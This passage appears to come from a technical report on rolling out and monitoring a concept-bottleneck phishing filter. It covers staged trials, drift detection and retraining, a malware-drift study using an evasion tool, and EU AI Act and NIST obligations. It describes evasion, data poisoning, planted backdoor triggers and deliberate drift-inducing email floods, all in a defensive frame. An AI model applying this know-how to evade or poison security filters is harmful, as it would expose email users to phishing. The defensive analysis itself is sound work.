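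A shadow deployment cannot show how attackers will respond, because senders see only the current filter's decisions, so the team also needs a limited live trial. It might randomly assign 5% of mailboxes to the CBM and 5% to the ordinary model, leaving the rest on the current filter. At first, the new models should only hold extra messages, while the current filter continues to block everything it normally would. A faulty model can then delay email but cannot let more phishing in. Once that works, the new models can make decisions on their own, with a switch that restores the current filter. The team should practise using the switch in advance.

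Live use on this scale involves too few phishing emails to compare detection rates. Each group of mailboxes receives about 50 a month, and an 80% chance of distinguishing 95% detection from 90% requires about 430 per group, which would take more than eight months to collect. Limited live use is better suited to finding delays, complaints and new behaviour by senders, while detection rates are still compared using shadow copies of the rest of the email.

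| Stage | Move on only if | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| Later data | At the same number of alerts, the CBM detects at least as much phishing as current practice in each test month | Detection falls by more than ten points during the test period |
| Shadow deployment | The CBM misses no more phishing than current practice, and analysts identify causes more often with its concepts than with the ordinary model's explanations | An attack team with 100 attempts per email gets more than 2% of working phishing emails through |
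| Limited live use | Users report fewer than 20 wrongly held emails per 100,000 | The switch to the current filter takes more than ten minutes, or the CBM releases a phishing email that leads to a stolen password and that the current filter would have blocked |
| Wider use, in steps of 10%, 30% and 100% of mailboxes | Every monitoring measure has stayed within its limits for a month | Any measure crosses the limit for stopping that the team set beforehand |

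Setting the criteria beforehand prevents the team from declaring success when the results happen to look favorable. If two filters are equally good and someone tests for a significant difference after each of ten equal batches of data, the chance of at least one false positive is about 19%, compared with the usual 5% for a single test.

The second row also applies when the CBM and the ordinary model catch the same amount of phishing. The organisation then has a reason to pay for concept labels only if the CBM's records help analysts understand decisions better than after-the-fact explanations do.

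### Monitoring concept by concept

For each email, an ordinary classifier produces one number for operators to monitor, while a CBM produces one for each concept. Changes in the concept numbers can show operators what has changed as well as alert them to a change.

The simplest measure is how often each concept fires. With 33,000 emails a day, a concept that normally appears in 8% of them will vary by about 0.15 percentage points through chance alone, and by more between weekdays and weekends. The monitor should therefore compare each Monday with earlier Mondays. It also needs strict warning thresholds. If it checks 100 concepts a day and each has a one-in-twenty chance of a false warning, operators will get about five false warnings a day. At one in a thousand, they will get about one every ten days.

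These overall rates mostly describe legitimate email. Phishing makes up only 0.1% of the total, so if every attacker stopped using time pressure, the overall rate would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. Operators have to track concepts separately among confirmed phishing emails to notice attackers changing their methods. With about 230 of these emails a week, a drop in the share using time pressure from 70% to 50% is more than six times the normal variation and is detectable within a week of the emails being confirmed.

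Rare combinations of concepts may be planted triggers, so operators need to count them separately. They can count sets of three, as in the acceptance checks on the training data, and investigate any set that was rare in training but suddenly becomes common among delivered emails.

Reviewers' changes to the scores provide a third signal. Suppose they changed "attachment request" from absent to present in 2% of reviewed emails in March and 7% in June. The encoder may be missing new wording, but the labelling guidelines may also have changed, or one reviewer may be careless or dishonest. Splitting the figure by reviewer helps separate these explanations. A low rate is weak evidence that the scores are accurate, because about a third of participants in the phishing study by Bogani and colleagues never edited anything. Analysts should therefore also relabel a weekly sample without seeing the scores,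 with extra emails for rare concepts.

The number of missed phishing emails is the most important measure, but it is known only after a delay. *Intrusion Detection under Incomplete Information* describes labels in security work as frequently delayed or noisy. If users have typically reported 60% of missed phishing within a week, six reports about last week's email suggest about ten misses in total. An operator who compared those six with a complete count of eight from an earlier week would conclude that the filter had improved when it had probably got worse.

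### Drift in malware families

Malware changes too, and readable rules could in principle show how. Jurečková and Jureček (2026) tested this in *Detecting and Explaining Malware Family Evolution Using Rule-Based Drift Analysis*, using six families of Windows malware, which are groups of programs that share code or come from the same tool. Like concept scores, the rules are meant to help an analyst see what changed, though the method is not a CBM.

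For each malware family, a program called RIPPER learned if-then rules that separate it from harmless files. The researchers then altered the malware with MAB-Malware, an automated attack tool that adds harmless data, renames file sections or erases the certificate and debugging fields until a detector no longer recognises the file. They kept only the altered files that evaded the detector and learned a second set of rules from them.

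The distance between two sets of rules is the share of files on which they give different answers:

d = (number of files on which the rules disagree) / (number of files).

Two halves of the same unaltered family also produce slightly different rules, so Jurečková and Jureček measured the distance between those rules as a baseline. For the Mokes family, the distance between original and altered files was up to 15 times the baseline. They set the drift threshold halfway between the average baseline distance and the average distance after alteration.

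The method was right in 92.08% of 480 experiments, which used between 3 and 100 features. Of its 38 errors, 18 came from the 80 experiments on DCRat and 13 from the 80 on Makoob. It made no errors on Mokes or another family, Agensla.

These results show that readable rules can reveal an abrupt change, but are weak evidence about natural drift. All the "evolved" files came from one attack tool on one occasion, whereas real malware families change gradually, in ways their developers choose. Calculating the threshold also requires examples of the altered malware, which a defender would not have before the change. The method also assumes that someone has already assigned each new file to the right family, which becomes harder as the family changes.

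The explanations need more testing as well. The paper's example rules label features only as f1, f2 and f3, with conditions such as "f1 between 10 and 48", and the researchers did not ask analysts whether comparing rules helped them. The malware and the harmless files also came from different collections, so some rules may describe differences between the collections rather than the malware.

Operators of a CBM could use the distance measure by fitting a new label predictor each month to recent concept scores and verdicts, then counting how often it disagrees with the current predictor on the same emails. As a baseline, they would compare predictors fitted to two random halves of a single month. A clear rise above the baseline would show that the link between concepts and verdicts has changed, and the weights would show which concepts are responsible.

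### When to retrain and attack the model again

A change in the data is not always a reason to change the model. At the end of the financial year, many more legitimate emails contain invoices, so a correct filter will detect more attachment requests. Retraining then might lead the filter to treat attachment requests as harmless.

| What operators observe | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A concept fires more often, but relabelled emails confirm its scores | A seasonal or business change | Keep the model and watch the false alarm rate |
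| Scores disagree more often with relabelled emails | New wording, or senders hiding the concept | Attack that concept, then retrain the encoder with the new examples |
| Scores are right but more verdicts are wrong | A missing concept or outdated weights | Revise the concept list or refit the label predictor |
| A rare combination spreads among delivered emails | A new campaign or a planted trigger | Hold matching emails and inspect the training data |
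| Analysts learn of a new attack method | Attackers have improved | Run attack tests at once, even if every other measure is stable |

Earlier test results do not automatically apply to a retrained filter, because it is a new model. The team should repeat the leakage, input-attack and backdoor tests, then run the new version briefly in shadow mode before it replaces the old one. It should also run full attack tests at fixed intervals, perhaps every three months, because attack methods improve even when the organisation's email traffic stays the same.

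Automatic retraining is risky because an attacker could send many unusual but harmless messages to set off a drift warning, knowing that the same messages will then enter the training data. New examples should first pass the same acceptance checks as the original training data.

### Whether the EU AI Act applies

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council (2024), puts most of its technical duties on "high-risk" systems. Many security filters are probably not high-risk. Annex III, which lists high-risk uses, includes safety components of critical infrastructure such as electricity and water supply, but under the act's recitals, a component used solely for cybersecurity is not a safety component.

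The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 take the same approach. They distinguish safety components from cybersecurity components, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The draft's examples of tools with no direct safety function include one that looks for intrusions in the communication networks of electricity grids. The guidelines are not binding, according to another law firm, Cuatrecasas.

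Annex III covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect financial fraud. According to the law firm William Fry, the draft guidelines would still treat a credit-scoring system with an added fraud-detection function as high-risk, unless the fraud detection is really a separate system with its own purpose. The annex also covers tools that monitor and evaluate employees' behaviour, which could include software that scores staff as possible insider threats.

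Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. A company that sells the same tool to an army and to an employer therefore cannot rely on this exclusion for the employer's use.

### Dates as of December 2026

The high-risk duties do not apply yet, because the EU postponed them in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I.

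A system on the market before the relevant date falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A public body that buys a filter now may therefore still have to meet the requirements.

Delayed technical standards were one reason for the postponement. A provider that follows an official "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching rule. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one such standard for high-risk systems had appeared by then. It covers quality management, so providers still have no official standard that specifies, for example, how many attacks a model must withstand.

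The act also allows providers to test a high-risk system in real conditions before they put it on the market, but they need a testing plan. Article 60 limits such tests to six months, with a possible extension of another six. The eight-month live comparison calculated above would need the extension.

### What a concept layer contributes to compliance

The main duties for high-risk systems concern logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Other organisations can use these duties as a checklist.

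Article 12 requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring after the system goes on sale. The article does not require concept scores, so an ordinary model with good logs can comply. Providers and the organisations using their systems must keep any logs they control for a suitable period of at least six months.

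Logging concept scores alongside decisions can make a log more informative, but it may still omit what people did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that recording inputs, outputs, model versions and errors is not enough when people work with AI systems, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. For the phishing filter, the log would also need to record who was responsible for an email, what the screen showed them, whether they had time to review it and any score they changed.

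Article 13, on transparency, requires that the people using the system be able to interpret its output, and that the instructions describe its limits and the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested. A concept score helps users interpret the output if it measures what its name suggests. A leaky score could mislead them by offering a clear but incomplete reason.

Article 14 covers human oversight. The people overseeing a system need to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. They also need to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They can override a decision by editing concepts, but a plain "release" or "block" button also works. Training, authority and enough time matter at least as much. For remote biometric identification, the article generally requires two competent people to confirm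 a match before anyone acts on it. This is a stricter version of the second approval suggested earlier for releasing dangerous email.

Article 15 uses "robustness" differently from most of the research discussed here. In the act, the word mainly means coping with errors, faults and inconsistencies, while resistance to deliberate attacks is treated as part of cybersecurity. The cybersecurity measures must address, where appropriate, poisoned training data, tampered pretrained components, adversarial inputs and attacks on confidentiality. A concept layer does not meet any of these requirements by itself, and it gives the provider more labels and scores to protect.

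The same article requires providers to declare their accuracy figures in the instructions. A buyer should interpret these figures using the share of its own inputs that are attacks. If a system detects 95% of attacks and has a 1% false alarm rate, the share of its alerts that are real could be 1% or 99%, depending on how common attacks are.

| Duty | What a concept layer can add | What the provider or operator still has to do |
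|---|---|---|
| Logging | Named scores for each decision | Record events automatically, keep the logs and protect them from tampering |
| Transparency | Readable reasons, if leakage is low | Describe the limits and publish test results |
| Human oversight | Specific points that a reviewer can question | Train staff, limit their workload, and provide an override and a safe way to stop |
| Accuracy and robustness | Earlier warning of some changes in the data | Measure performance, prepare a fallback and control feedback from outputs into training |
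| Cybersecurity | Almost nothing without further defences | Test and defend against poisoning, altered inputs and theft of information |

The act also requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a component to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. A provider that builds a CBM on a small open-source encoder may therefore have no right to the information about the encoder's training data that it needs to rule out a backdoor. Under the Digital Omnibus, a system counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if it meets the relevant conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on digital products.

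Retraining can also have legal consequences. A change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or the system's purpose. A provider that expects to retrain its label predictor every few months should describe those updates, and the tests that follow them, in the original assessment.

### NIST's guidance on attacks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers voluntary guidance on some matters the AI Act leaves open. Its *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) provides a common vocabulary for attacks and defences. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities, and by the stage at which they occur. For models that classify or predict, the main groups are evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks.

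An evaluator can use these groups to check a test plan for obvious gaps. Evasion covers input attacks on the encoder, including those that falsify only the concepts. Poisoning covers false concept labels, false verdicts and tampering with downloaded encoders. Privacy attacks include attempts to learn about the training data or the model from its answers, and these attempts are easier if the service displays exact concept scores. NIST's vocabulary includes no pass marks for these tests, so the organisation must choose its own limits, such as the 2% in the example trial, and justify them.
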